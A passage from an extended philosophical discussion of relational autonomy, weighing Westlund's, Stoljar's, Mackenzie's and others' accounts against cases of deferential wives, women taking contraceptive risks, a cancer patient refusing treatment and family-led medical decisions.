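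Westlund doesn't reach this verdict just because the wife is subordinate. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, at home and in society. One is prepared to respond to other people's criticisms, even if they never convince her, and the other isn't. Westlund thinks only the first is autonomous, although the two may hold the same beliefs and keep the same rules. If Westlund is right, a counsellor can't tell from how obediently a woman lives whether she is autonomous.

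Natalie Stoljar, commenting on Westlund in the same symposium as Benson, objects that both women endorse their faith and regard it as essential to who they are, so the values of the woman who answers her critics are no more truly her own than those of the woman who doesn't. Westlund largely accepts this, and says the discussion persuaded her that autonomy and authenticity don't always go together. In her view, autonomy depends on whether a woman takes responsibility for her values, not on whether they express her deepest self.

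James Rocha, another commentator, thinks that Westlund counts too many people as autonomous. A woman may have absorbed sexist values so completely that she can defend them against anyone. Rocha thinks that oppression has harmed her by giving her those values, which undermine her self-respect, and that calling her autonomous makes the harm hard to describe. Philosophers often resist his conclusion because they fear that people will treat her with less respect if they think she isn't autonomous. Rocha replies that people owe respect to anyone capable of autonomy, so they should reason with her and not coerce her.

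Westlund answers that a woman who holds herself answerable must have some humility about her values and be open to finding that she can't defend them. A woman who wins arguments but is too confident in them fails this test. If she is open in this way, her values no longer simply control her, however she acquired them. This is a good reply to Rocha's example of the woman who can out-argue everyone, but it doesn't cover a woman who listens sincerely to each criticism and still weighs it by standards she absorbed along with her values. In a later chapter, *Answerability*, Stoljar argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy.

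Westlund's standard may also favour the articulate. People learn to answer for themselves through education, open debate and contact with views unlike their own. Stoljar points out that girls in a society that denies them schooling may never develop the disposition, so the standard could be hardest to meet for the women whose oppression prompted the theory. Other women may have the disposition but never meet anyone who questions them. Westlund counts these women as autonomous, since most people hold some values that nobody has challenged. She also thinks that most traditions are complex enough to offer some basis for criticism.

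Westlund doesn't require a wife to defend her deference successfully, or to give reasons whenever she is asked. A shy woman who says she has never thought about why she defers, but would like to, might therefore be more answerable than a fluent one with a prepared speech. But a counsellor has to judge mostly from conversation, and may well overestimate how answerable the fluent woman is.

The last dispute is over whether Westlund's view is as neutral as she intends. Christman asks why it should matter that a woman answers to other people. If the point is to make sure she has thought her values through, he says, a cleverly programmed machine could question her just as well. If the point is that people ought to relate to one another in a certain way, the account contains an ideal that reasonable people reject. Benson makes the related objection that anyone who holds herself answerable applies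 a standard to herself, and people disagree about who owes whom an explanation, and for what. A wife who believes that her marriage concerns only her husband and God may find a counsellor's questions improper.

Westlund replies that a woman can be answerable without believing in answerability, just as other theorists require her to endorse her motives but not their theory. What counts as a fair challenge is itself open to argument. Westlund says she is still grappling with these objections, and she has come to doubt that formal accounts like hers differ sharply from weakly substantive ones like Benson's. Benson seems to be right that her account isn't wholly neutral, but it still leaves room for a great many ways of life, including hierarchical ones.

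### What a counsellor would look for

Hill doesn't say whether the wife belongs to a religious community. Suppose she does, and her church teaches wives to follow their husbands. Suppose also that before the move she asks a counsellor to help her settle in a city where she knows nobody. A counsellor who respected the tradition would talk about finding a congregation, keeping up with old friends and getting through the first winter.

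Some of the accounts would change this conversation very little. A counsellor using Frankfurt's would listen for ambivalence, which any attentive listener would notice anyway. A counsellor using Benson's would notice whether the wife apologises for having an opinion, or can't say what she would like without first mentioning what her husband would like. Garnett's distinction between love and obedience may come out in ordinary stories about the marriage, such as what she does when her husband wants something bad for him. The counsellor can learn all this without asking her to examine her church's teaching. Acting on it is riskier, because a woman who learns to trust her own judgement may start to use it at home.

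Christman's test is harder to apply without her noticing. It concerns how she would react if she thought critically about the origins of her deference, and the only reliable way to find out is to get her to do so. She might take a question about how her parents made decisions as friendly interest, but a counsellor who keeps going until she has judged her own upbringing has gone beyond helping her move house. Friedman's threshold is easier to check, because the counsellor may only need to hear what she cares about most and whether the move serves it. Friedman thinks she would be more autonomous if she gave up the norm of obedience, so a counsellor who wanted her to be as autonomous as possible would have a reason to continue even then. But Friedman does not say that a counsellor should have this aim.

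On Westlund's account, somebody has to question the wife. *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife*, a University of California dissertation that largely sides with Westlund, recommends doing so. It compares Hill's wife with an anti-feminist who has autonomously committed herself to deferring to her husband. It proposes engaging both women in "justificatory dialogue", in which people ask for and give reasons, and holds that this can strengthen their autonomy without disrespecting it. This is plausible, because a counsellor who asks a woman for her reasons treats her as someone who has them. But an adviser who respects tradition avoids pressing her for reasons. Questions from her minister or an older woman in the congregation would depart less from that approach. She may also answer to them but refuse to discuss her marriage with a stranger. Westlund thinks people owe answers only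 to legitimate challenges, so the counsellor could learn very little from her refusal.

A counsellor who agreed with Hill would want to know whether the wife regards herself as her husband's equal, and would have to disagree with her if she didn't. If her church teaches that husbands lead but that both spouses have equal worth, the counsellor could appeal to that teaching and so help her live by it. If it teaches that wives matter less, the counsellor can't both accept Hill's view and help her live by that teaching.

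## Women who took contraceptive risks and Stoljar's argument about oppressive norms

The Deferential Wife is an invented character who defers about everything, whereas real women may follow an oppressive norm in one part of life and manage the rest well. In *Taking Chances* (1975), the American sociologist Kristin Luker asked why women who could get contraception had ended up seeking abortions at a California clinic. Many were middle-class and seemed well adjusted, which didn't fit the usual picture of people who neglect birth control.

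Family planning workers commonly attributed unwanted pregnancies to ignorance or neurosis. In *The Causes of Unwanted Pregnancy*, Irons (1977) describes how the counsellors she directed at a Planned Parenthood branch in Charlotte, North Carolina, tried both explanations. When women they had taught about contraception came back pregnant, the counsellors practised explaining it and rewrote their pamphlets. Then they wondered whether the women were neurotic, as psychoanalysts had suggested for decades, but most were healthy and managed the rest of their lives well. Eventually the counsellors listened to the women's own reasons, which often included pressure from a partner, wanting to test their fertility, or feeling that they had no choice.

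Irons reports that Luker also started from women's own accounts, holding open-ended interviews with women seeking abortions and drawing her categories from their answers. Sociologists call this approach grounded theory. Luker treated the work as a pilot study, meant to produce hypotheses for others to test. Of the women she interviewed, 86 percent had used contraception effectively at some time, and over half of these had used a prescription method, so ignorance of contraception couldn't explain much of their risk-taking.

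Luker's hypothesis was that the women had weighed drawbacks against benefits. Beynon-Jones (2013), in *‘We view that as contraceptive failure’*, lists some of the drawbacks of contraception, such as side effects and regular visits to clinicians. One drawback was social, because to get and use contraception a woman had to acknowledge, to herself and often to a doctor, that she was planning to have sex. The drawbacks of pregnancy would come later, if at all, and pregnancy might even bring a benefit, such as finding out whether her boyfriend was committed to her. Luker concluded that the risk-taking was rational, although "often in the presence of faulty data".

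A woman might take the pill while she has a steady boyfriend and stop when they break up. Staying on it would mean that she expects to sleep with someone she hasn't met yet, and she doesn't think of herself as that sort of person. Some months later she meets a man she likes and has sex without contraception, because one night probably won't make her pregnant. She is neither ignorant nor obviously disturbed, but she has accepted a considerable risk to avoid looking like a woman who plans for sex.

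### The feminist intuition

Natalie Stoljar accepted that Luker's interviewees were rational, and asked whether they were autonomous. Her essay *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) argues that many of them meet every procedural condition for autonomy, yet feminists judge that something is wrong with their autonomy. In her view, the best explanation is that the women acted on false and oppressive norms about women. If so, a norm's content can undermine autonomy, and purely procedural accounts are mistaken.

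Stoljar wants to explain what she calls the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous" (quoted in Lee 2022, *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*). She found such norms in Luker's interviews. Some were about sex, for example that it is wrong before marriage and that a woman shouldn't plan or initiate it. The norms about motherhood held that bearing children makes a woman worthier, that a woman who can't bear them is a poor choice of wife, and that it is normal for a woman to secure a husband by proving her fertility to him or his family.

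Stoljar tests five procedural conditions, and Lee grants that the women satisfy all of them. The woman who stopped taking the pill, for example, clearly could satisfy them.

- *The counterfactual condition.* This is Christman's earlier test of whether she would have resisted. A girl who learns from her mother and friends that nice girls don't plan for sex probably thinks she is learning how to behave, so she has no reason to resist.
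- *Coherence.* Her preferences must have a consistent order, and her beliefs mustn't contradict one another. She wants sex, would rather not prepare for it, and thinks pregnancy unlikely. She may have the odds wrong, but she isn't contradicting herself.
- *Endorsement.* She must approve of the desire that moves her. She may well think better of herself for having come off the pill.
- *Self-knowledge.* She must know what is moving her. If she can tell an interviewer that taking the pill made her feel cheap, she seems to know.
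- *Inhibiting factors.* Nothing may have blocked her reflection, as drugs or threats would. Nobody drugged or threatened her.

A defender of procedural accounts could appeal to a lack of self-knowledge. If one drawback of contraception is having to admit to oneself that one is planning sex, some of the women may have avoided it by not quite admitting their plans. That looks like self-deception, which the defender can count as a failure of autonomy without mentioning oppressive norms. But this reply doesn't cover a woman who knowingly took the risk in the hope that a pregnancy would get her a proposal, and the feminist intuition is at least as strong in her case.

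The defender could also count a sexist upbringing as an inhibiting factor. But every upbringing affects how people reflect, so the defender would have to explain which ones block reflection. If the defender says the oppressive ones do, the account depends on the content of what the girl learned, which is what Stoljar wanted to show.

Stoljar's own explanation relies on normative competence, roughly the ability to recognise and apply the standards that bear on a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, a sadistic tyrant's son who grows up to admire his father and share his desires. JoJo endorses his cruelty, but Wolf thinks he isn't free, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. Stoljar similarly argues that a woman who believes motherhood increases her worth can't see that this belief is false, because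 she has internalised it.

### Ruling oneself and being right

Like Garnett, Paul Benson objects to theories that restrict the content of autonomous choices. He thinks they confuse ruling oneself with choosing rightly. Much of the point of autonomy is that people may live by their own values even when those values are mistaken.

Stoljar can reply that competence is an ability, and that people don't always use their abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Benson himself says normatively competent people can choose what is wrong or value what is bad. On this view, a woman who thinks the rule against planning is nonsense, but can't bring herself to ask a pharmacist for contraceptives, still has the competence that autonomy requires. She loses it only if she can no longer see what is wrong with the rule.

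This helps, but it doesn't fully answer Benson. Two sisters might grow up with different relatives, one taught that a woman's worth depends on having children and the other taught that it doesn't. Each absorbs the lesson so deeply that she can't seriously imagine being wrong. On Stoljar's account, only the first lacks autonomy, although neither has thought harder than the other and they differ only in that the second happened to be taught something true. Wolf would accept this result, since she thinks freedom involves being able to track what is really right. Anyone who thinks autonomy means living by one's own values probably won't.

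Lee raises a related problem using a character borrowed from Diana Meyers, a macho man who beats his wife to remind her of her place and respects himself for it. He has also absorbed false norms and can't see that they are false. By Stoljar's reasoning, he should therefore lack autonomy as much as the women Luker interviewed. Lee finds this implausible, because sexist norms give him power and advantages while they restrict what the women can do. Stoljar could accept that his upbringing controls him too, but then her theory would no longer explain why the women's case seemed special to feminists. Lee proposes considering people's social position as well as what they can perceive.

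### What the women had really internalised

In a 2013 objection that Lee sets out, Elizabeth Sperry argues that Stoljar was too quick to assume the women had internalised these norms. A woman in the 1960s had strong economic reasons to marry, and if she wanted to, she had to deal with men who wouldn't consider her a "real woman" until she proved her fertility. She could think their attitude ridiculous and still get pregnant because of it. Sperry also points to interviewees who simply seemed to enjoy risk. One had stopped using contraception because being responsible for it kept her from enjoying sex. Sperry reads her decision as a protest against desires deformed by oppression.

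Sperry's objection does not refute Stoljar's principle, and Sperry accepts that a modest number of the women may have lacked autonomy in Stoljar's sense. But the objection makes the principle much harder to apply. A woman can behave the same way because she believes a norm or because she is coping with other people who believe it, and an outsider with a theory about oppression may be inclined to conclude that she believes it.

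Irons surveyed 120 women in four equal groups: effective users of contraception, women having a first abortion, women having a repeat abortion, and women carrying an unwanted pregnancy to term. The women carrying their pregnancies to term held significantly less feminist views than the rest. Those having abortions were much more like the effective users of contraception, and differed significantly only in having less liberated attitudes to sex.

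Luker's interviewees were all seeking abortions. If they resembled the abortion clients in Irons's survey, more of them had probably absorbed the norm against planning for sex than the idea that motherhood makes a woman worthier. Irons's groups were small and surveyed in another state, so this is only suggestive, but it does count against assuming that the women accepted every norm on the list.

### Whether the intuition is shared

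Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, reports that Marilyn Friedman has a different feminist intuition, which she proposes as a rival to Stoljar's: women in traditional, subordinate roles often live by values worth caring about, without being slavish. The two intuitions don't strictly conflict, since a woman's values can be worth caring about even if she can't question them. But Stoljar starts from a judgement that feminists are supposed to share and argues for the best explanation of it, so her argument is weaker if many feminists don't share that judgement.

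People who feel that something went wrong for Luker's interviewees may not think the women lacked autonomy. Other people's disapproval made it harder than it should have been for women to use contraception, and the women responded sensibly to this unfair burden. Someone can object to the burden without faulting how they chose. This seems the most natural reading of Luker's cost-benefit account, and it fits the women Sperry describes better than Stoljar's reading does. Stoljar's is more convincing for a woman who would still feel ashamed of taking the pill even if nobody else could find out.

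Friedman also has a moral reason for preferring theories that ignore content. If two theories are about equally convincing, she would choose the less demanding one, because people who accept a demanding theory will see more others as failures and respect fewer of them. Daventry replies that it is disrespectful to deny a woman's autonomy if she has it, but the theories disagree about whether she does. Nobody rejects a moral theory as disrespectful because it implies that many people act wrongly.

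Daventry also argues that saying someone lacks autonomy has fewer implications than critics fear. It needn't justify interfering with her, because having the authority to run one's own life requires less than succeeding in running it. A theorist can still admire how skilfully Luker's interviewees handled the options they had, since autonomy comes in degrees. Nor does it mean blaming them, because Stoljar is criticising the society that taught them the norms. Meyers worries that a demanding theory leaves oppressed women to repair their own autonomy. Daventry answers that those who cause oppression or benefit from it have at least as great a duty to repair the damage. Stoljar, too, argued in 2024 that saying someone lacks autonomy doesn't in itself disrespect her.

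This is a good defence of philosophers who write about women they will never meet. But Daventry concedes in a footnote that telling someone to her face that she lacks freedom or virtue would probably be disrespectful. An adviser is always talking to the woman herself. If he decides that she isn't autonomous, he must either tell her so or steer the conversation based on that judgement without telling her, and hiding it may be more disrespectful.

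Christman makes a political objection to theories that place some conditions of autonomy outside a person's own mind. He argues that they commit their supporters to perfectionism, the view that the state may promote a particular idea of the good life, and that perfectionism is indefensible. Stoljar rejects both claims in *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism*. She seems right about the first, because a definition of autonomy doesn't settle what a government should do about it. But if autonomy requires freedom from certain false norms, an adviser who sets out to promote autonomy has a reason to work against those norms in the client's mind.

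### Sorting a tradition's norms

An adviser who accepts Stoljar's argument faces the choice between promoting autonomy and respecting tradition separately for each norm. Helping a client live by an acceptable norm doesn't harm her autonomy, but helping her live by an oppressive one may entrench the harm that norm does to it. The adviser therefore has to judge which of the tradition's norms are oppressive, probably without being asked to.

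An adviser can easily reject some norms, such as the belief that an infertile woman is worthless as a wife, and will often find people within the client's tradition who reject them too. The rule against sex before marriage is harder to classify. Stoljar includes it among the norms she criticises, and people have used it to shame women while excusing men. But many believers apply it to both sexes, for reasons unrelated to a woman's worth. If the adviser classes the rule as oppressive, they take sides against the client's religion, but if they class it as acceptable, they have to explain why, since it made it harder for unmarried women to use contraception, just as the other norms about sex did.

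Beynon-Jones describes research by Paxson in Greece, where men were expected to take the lead in sex and women to be passive. Contraception that women controlled went against this norm because a woman had to prepare for sex in advance, but abortion did not, since she could arrange it privately afterwards. Family planning programmes then stigmatised abortion and urged women to plan, without acknowledging that planning was stigmatised too. Paxson argues that this burdened women more than it freed them. Female passivity looks like a clear case of an oppressive norm, so an adviser persuaded by Stoljar would want to help a woman give it up, but her husband and neighbours would still expect it of her.

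Advisers can sometimes avoid the problem by making a norm easier to break. The woman who stopped taking the pill might be glad to hear of a clinic where nobody knows her, or of a method that needs no preparation just before sex. If she is only coping with other people's disapproval, as Sperry suspects many women were, this may be all she needs, and an adviser who respects her tradition could offer it too. But if she believes that decent women don't plan for sex, a discreet clinic won't change her mind. The adviser then has to argue with her about what decency requires, or let her go on taking the risk.

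## A patient who refuses treatment and patients who leave decisions to their families

The Australian philosopher Catriona Mackenzie describes a patient, Mrs H, who has told her doctors that she wants to die and will accept no more treatment if her cancer spreads. Surgeons have amputated her leg below the knee as a last resort against an aggressive bone cancer, and chemotherapy has made her hair fall out. Her doctors think she has quite a good chance of surviving in the short and medium term. But her husband has recently left her because he is ashamed of her and thinks her disability would be too great a burden. Mrs H judges herself by her community's norms of traditional femininity, and without him she feels worthless and sees no reason to live.

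Mrs H appears in Mackenzie's *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo* (2019), the Spanish translation of a 2008 paper. Mackenzie based her on a real case, described by a doctor who doubted that respect for autonomy helps with difficult medical decisions. Like some of the women Stoljar wrote about, Mrs H may be acting on a norm that harms her, but her doctors have to decide how to respond.

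Doctors normally let a competent adult refuse treatment, whatever her reasons. Mackenzie compares Mrs H with Ms B, a 43-year-old who had run a hospital's social work department. An illness of the spinal cord left Ms B paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator, which she asked her British hospital to switch off. Psychiatrists found her competent, then changed their minds, then found her competent again, and the hospital kept the ventilator on. It offered to wean her off it gradually, but she refused because she expected a slow and painful death. In 2002 she won her case in the High Court, where Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss held that her right to decide outweighed the staff's view of what was best for her.

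Butler-Sloss relied on the philosopher Kim Atkins's argument that nobody can experience another person's illness from the inside, so others should be humble about judging what would make that person's life good. Mackenzie agrees that this is a reason to listen carefully to patients, but doesn't think it settles what to do about Mrs H. A doctor could work hard to see Mrs H's life as she sees it, and still conclude that she has adopted her husband's opinion of her.

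### Why the doctors should try to change her mind

On Mackenzie's account, even decisions that express who a person is have authority over her life only if she regards herself as "able, and authorized, to speak for herself", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the paper. To do so, she needs to respect herself as other people's moral equal, trust her own judgement and feelings, and think her life is worthwhile. People can develop and keep these attitudes only if others recognise them as having a say, so a husband who treats his wife as worthless can damage her authority over her own life.

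Ms B had all these attitudes. As a Christian she found her decision very hard, but she trusted it enough to sue the hospital. Mrs H doesn't think of herself as someone with rights and can't imagine a future different from the one she expected as a wife.

This is close to Benson's account of the woman whose husband convinced her that she was going mad, but Mackenzie derives a duty from it. She argues that accepting Mrs H's refusal at this point, for the reasons Mrs H gives, would not respect her autonomy. In her view, the staff should first treat Mrs H as someone to whom things matter and try to understand how she sees her situation, then try to change how she sees it, preferably with help from her family and friends. Mrs H sews very well, and she might come to value herself as a seamstress, a friend or a grandmother. Mackenzie expects this to be slow and difficult, but thinks it need not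 be coercive or paternalistic if the staff are sensitive.

Since Mrs H is refusing treatment that she may never need, her doctors can talk to her for weeks without overriding her decision. They would face a harder choice if the cancer spread and she still refused. Mackenzie rejects coercion as a way of promoting autonomy, and treating a competent woman against her will would clearly be coercive, so the refusal would have to stand even if Mrs H gave the same reasons as before. On this reading, Mackenzie's argument applies to how the doctors talk to Mrs H and gives them no power to overrule her. That makes it easier to accept, since few people would admire a doctor who heard a woman call herself worthless and simply recorded her refusal.

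Ms B's experience is still a reason for caution. At one point she seemed relieved that the ventilator was still on, and the hospital later used this as evidence that she wasn't competent. She explained that she had only been glad that she didn't have to say goodbye to her friends and family yet. Staff who have spent their careers saving lives may well look harder for flaws in a refusal than in a consent. Suppose Mrs H's husband came back and told her to have every treatment available, and she agreed because he wanted it. She would have no more self-respect than before, so on Mackenzie's account the staff should talk to her about this decision too. A busy ward would probably book the chemotherapy without that conversation. In a later chapter, *Relational autonomy in feminist bioethics*, Stoljar and Mackenzie (2023) discuss the objection that this kind of respect is too demanding to be practical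 in health care.

Christman worries that theories like Mackenzie's encourage people to interfere with anyone they judge not to be autonomous. Mackenzie replies that Christman's own theory would probably also count Mrs H as lacking autonomy, because it requires a capacity for reflection undistorted by depression, intimidation or a poor education. Any demanding theory therefore needs a safeguard against misuse. Mackenzie's is to set a low threshold for the right to be free from state paternalism, and to treat fuller personal autonomy as a matter of degree that can vary from one part of life to another.

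Stoljar denied that her view committed her to perfectionism, but Mackenzie accepts the label. Mackenzie thinks autonomy is an important part of a good life, at least in a modern liberal society, and that institutions should promote it. She also thinks many different lives can be good. An adviser who agreed with her would openly try to promote Mrs H's autonomy, though not necessarily by turning her against her community. Being a grandmother is a traditional role too, and Mrs H could take pride in it without rejecting what her community believes about wives. But if the people around her honour only married women, the staff will have to help her question that belief.

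### Freedom, skill and self-respect

In a chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection, Mackenzie later divided autonomy into three dimensions. *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie* (Penczek, 2024) lists the seven conditions Mackenzie groups under them. The table applies these conditions to the two patients.

| Dimension | Conditions | Mrs H | Ms B before the ruling |
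|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Enough freedom, and access to worthwhile opportunities | Free to refuse, but with few prospects that she can see | Not free, because the ventilator stays on |
| Self-governance | An authentic sense of who one is and what matters, and the skills to live by it | Doubtful, because she has hardly reflected on who she is | Strong |
| Self-authorization | Taking responsibility for one's reasons, having the right attitudes to oneself, and recognition by others | Weak, especially since her husband left | Strong in her own attitudes, but the hospital denies her recognition |

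In *Relational autonomy*, Mackenzie calls the three dimensions of autonomy distinct but causally interacting. She does not treat them as separate concepts or as parts of one more basic idea. Ms B was well able to govern herself, but she did not get the freedom she wanted until a court recognised her authority. *Safeguarding Vulnerable Autonomy* points out that a vulnerable patient, even with full legal capacity, can't control whether others respect her decisions.

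Penczek thinks the theory needs at least one more condition for judging particular decisions: a decision should fit the person's practical identity, or her sense of who she is and what matters to her. Mrs H's refusal would easily meet this condition. She thinks of herself as a wife and her husband has left, so she sees no reason to go on. If anything is wrong with the decision, it is how she came to see herself this way, or how little she values herself now.

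Her doctors may harm one dimension of her autonomy by helping another. Accepting the refusal at once protects her freedom but may confirm her belief that nobody thinks her life is worth saving, while questioning it may confirm her belief that her opinions don't count. Christman notes that whether someone is autonomous can depend partly on what the person trying to help her does. So the doctors should probably first record the refusal and promise to honour it unless she changes her mind. They can then ask about her reasons, and she will know they aren't looking for an excuse to ignore her.

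There is another reason to put Mrs H's freedom first. Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, argues that if autonomy by definition requires certain social relationships, it can't be used to identify who should be protected from paternalism. On such a view, Mrs H's husband made her less autonomous by treating her with contempt. It would be perverse if his contempt also gave her doctors more right to overrule her. Mackenzie can avoid this result because she sets such a low threshold for protection from paternalism, but then the low threshold, not the richer account of autonomy, protects Mrs H.

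### When relatives hear the diagnosis first

Mrs H speaks to her doctors for herself, but in many families relatives expect to hear a serious diagnosis in the patient's place and to decide about treatment. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) examined these expectations among 800 people aged 65 and over in Los Angeles County. The researchers recruited 200 people from each of four ethnic groups through 31 senior citizens' centres and matched them with interviewers of the same background. The interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, and asked what the doctor should say and who should decide about life support.

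| Percentage who agreed | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 47 | 65 | 88 | 87 |
| The doctor should tell the patient that she will probably die | 35 | 48 | 63 | 69 |
| The patient should make the decision about life support | 28 | 41 | 60 | 65 |

At least 90 percent of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. Fifty-seven percent of Korean Americans and 45 percent of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide about life support. Slightly fewer Mexican Americans wanted the patient to decide.

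Ethnicity predicted these attitudes better than any other factor in the study, but it would be a poor guide to what a particular patient wants. More than a quarter of the Korean Americans thought the patient should decide about life support, and about a third of the European Americans didn't. Korean Americans' attitudes also varied with age, with only 25 percent of those aged 81 or over wanting the doctor to tell the patient about the cancer, compared with 52 percent of the younger ones.

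Some people may want to know their diagnosis without wanting to decide what to do about it. Among Mexican Americans, 83 percent of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favoured telling the patient about the cancer, compared with 60 percent of the others. But they were no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support. A doctor should therefore ask separately whether a patient wants to know the diagnosis and whether they want to make the decisions.

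The respondents were elderly volunteers from one urban region, so Blackhall and colleagues warned against generalising too far. The questions were also about what should happen to "a patient", so a respondent who wanted doctors to spare other people bad news might still want to hear her own.

Recent research from China describes families who have more power than this. According to *Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors* (2024), doctors there customarily inform relatives even when the patient can make decisions, sometimes before telling the patient. Some families ask doctors to help them deceive the patient. *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders* (2025) reports interviews with palliative care staff in mainland China. A nurse remembered an old man who always wanted to go home to die, but whose family refused. A geriatrician described a 97-year-old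 man who had recovered from respiratory failure and said he didn't want intensive care or a breathing tube if it happened again and he was unlikely to recover. About a month later his condition worsened. His daughter was distraught and his son insisted on doing everything possible, so doctors intubated him twice and cut an opening in his windpipe. He died soon afterwards.

### Confucian family consent

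Defenders of family consent do not think it takes anything away from the patient. *How Does Confucianism Influence Health Behaviors, Health Outcomes and Medical Decisions* (2022), a review of research, explains that in Confucian thought nobody can live a good life independently of others. On this view, the family's consent matters more than the patient's, and relatives may keep bad news from her to spare her needless suffering. Blackhall and colleagues cite an Italian oncologist who said people in Italy similarly saw autonomy as isolating and burdensome for someone very ill.

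In 1997, the philosopher Ruiping Fan gave this idea a theoretical form by contrasting self-determination with "family-determination" and calling them incommensurable principles of autonomy. If he is right, a doctor can't show that family-determination is flawed by objecting that it gives the patient too little say, because that objection already assumes self-determination.

*對自主的再思考* (Rethinking Autonomy), a paper by a member of a Taiwanese hospital ethics committee, finds value in including the family in the concept of autonomy but raises two worries about Fan's approach. The approach may reinforce the idea that either the patient or the family must decide, when they could decide together. It may also favour the family's patriarch and expose patients to pressure and harm. The second worry is more serious, because "the family decides" often means that particular relatives decide. In the case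 of the 97-year-old, the son insisted on treatment, and the doctors followed his wishes although the old man had made his own clear.

A Confucian could answer that the son misunderstood his duty, and that a good son would have honoured his father's wishes. But *Who defines good and bad* (2026) describes a conflict within filial piety. Patients may hope for a dignified death, while their children believe duty requires them to insist on treatment. Such a son may be devoted to his father and following his tradition as he understands it, so better family feeling alone wouldn't solve the problem.

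Chinese law does not leave every decision to relatives. *Improving Chinese patients' autonomy in medical decision-making through policy frameworks* (2025) explains that Article 1219 of the Civil Code requires doctors to inform close relatives and get their authorization if the patient lacks awareness or is too psychologically fragile to be told. The second exception could be very wide in practice, because relatives who want to keep a diagnosis from a patient will usually say that she couldn't bear it, and a doctor can't easily check this claim without talking to her.

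The custom has also existed outside Confucian societies. Blackhall and colleagues mention a 1961 survey in which 90 percent of American doctors said they didn't tell cancer patients their diagnosis. By 1979, 97 percent had a policy of telling them. American doctors reversed their tradition within a generation, so an adviser shouldn't assume another community's tradition is fixed.

### Telling support from pressure

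Even patients who make their own decisions usually listen to their families. The bioethicist Anita Ho, in *Relational autonomy or undue pressure*, argues that a strong focus on autonomy has made clinicians suspicious of anyone who influences a patient. Her test is roughly whether the family's involvement supports the patient's overall agency. A father might refuse an exhausting treatment partly to spare his daughter months of nursing him. If her welfare is among the things he cares about most, he is acting on his own values, and the staff have no reason to discount his decision. Menon (2020) similarly proposes that relational autonomy can justify relatives and staff helping a competent patient make decisions.

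Ho is right that influence isn't the same as pressure, but clinicians can't easily judge someone's agency as a whole from a few conversations. *She's Not Ready to Give Up Yet!*, in which clinicians describe a patient whose relative seemed to dominate her decisions, offers a narrower test. Under this test, a relative who pleads with a patient not to give up usually leaves her free to decide, but one who abuses her or makes credible threats may not. This protects families from needless interference by staff, but it can miss subtler pressure. For example, a mother who needs her son's help to get to the bathroom may agree with him about everything even if he never threatens her.

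Blackler's *Compromised Autonomy* uses a case based on a clinical ethics consultation to discuss families who coerce or manipulate a patient near the end of life. Blackler thinks families compromise a patient's autonomy when they pressure him into decisions that don't fit his earlier values. This test is useful when a man has refused intensive care for years and agrees to it only after his wife has spent an hour in tears at his bedside. But people near death often change their minds without pressure, as *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics* notes. The test also fails if the pressure began long ago, because a woman who has given way to her husband throughout her marriage is following her earlier values when she gives way again.

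A clinician could learn more by asking the patient what would happen if she disagreed with her family. She might laugh and say that they would argue for a week and then do as she liked. Or she might say that her son would stop visiting. Her answer won't settle every case, but the clinician will learn something about the relationship as well as the decision. The clinician should ask without the son in the room, even though some families will find that offensive.

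### Whether asking first is neutral

Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to hear about their illness and take part in decisions, or would rather leave this to their families. The doctor should respect either answer. They argue that forcing autonomy on a patient against her deepest values could be another form of the old idea that the doctor knows best.

This means doctors much less often have to choose between promoting autonomy and respecting tradition. A Korean American woman who wants her son to make the decisions can leave them to him, and her neighbour who wants to know everything can find out. The doctor doesn't have to guess what they want from their surnames, or persuade either of them to live differently.

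But asking first isn't neutral, because it lets the patient choose who decides. Blackhall and colleagues accept this, and say that doctors who allow family-centred decisions are not abandoning individual autonomy. Fan's supporters could object that in their families no individual has that power, so the doctor has applied the Western principle before the patient answers. The question can also cause the harm the family wanted to prevent. If a doctor asks a woman after a biopsy whether she would want to know about anything serious, she will probably guess the result.

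Doctors can reduce this harm by asking every new patient the same questions before any tests. This procedure isn't neutral, but keeping quiet also takes a side, because it gives the relatives the last word. Asking first is still the better policy because its mistakes are easier to correct. A patient who wants her son to decide can say so when asked, whereas a patient who wants to decide for herself may never learn that there was anything to decide if nobody asks her. Doctors must also act on the answers, since the 97-year-old had told his doctor exactly what he wanted and it made no difference.

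The same conflict arises when a patient tells the doctor to ask her son. Mackenzie accepts that a woman can be a confident, effective teacher and still be comfortable leaving all the family's financial decisions to her husband. A patient may be just as comfortable leaving medical decisions to her son. But she may also do it because, like Mrs H, she doesn't think her own opinion is worth hearing. The doctor may help to silence her if he just calls the son, but if he presses her for reasons, he is promoting her autonomy after she has asked him to talk to someone else. He can at least tell her, with her son listening, that she may take the decision back at any time.

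## A woman without legal or practical power over her life

The American philosopher Marina Oshana imagines a woman she calls Taliban Woman, who lives in Afghanistan under the Taliban regime before 2001. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* notes that she has embraced her life there. But unlike a patient who lets her son decide about her treatment, she can't take her decisions back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Oshana's description of such a woman's life. She is not allowed to support herself financially. Her husband has legal custody of their children, and if he dies it will pass to his male relatives. She has no say in what schooling her daughters get or how long it lasts. She must wear a burqa in public, and she can travel only with a male relative and with permission from a male relative or a religious elder. If she shows any independence, she can expect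 swift and harsh punishment.

Frankfurt, Christman, Friedman and Westlund would all want to know how the woman thinks about her life before deciding whether she is autonomous. Oshana would conclude that the woman isn't autonomous without needing to know this.

### Autonomy as actual power

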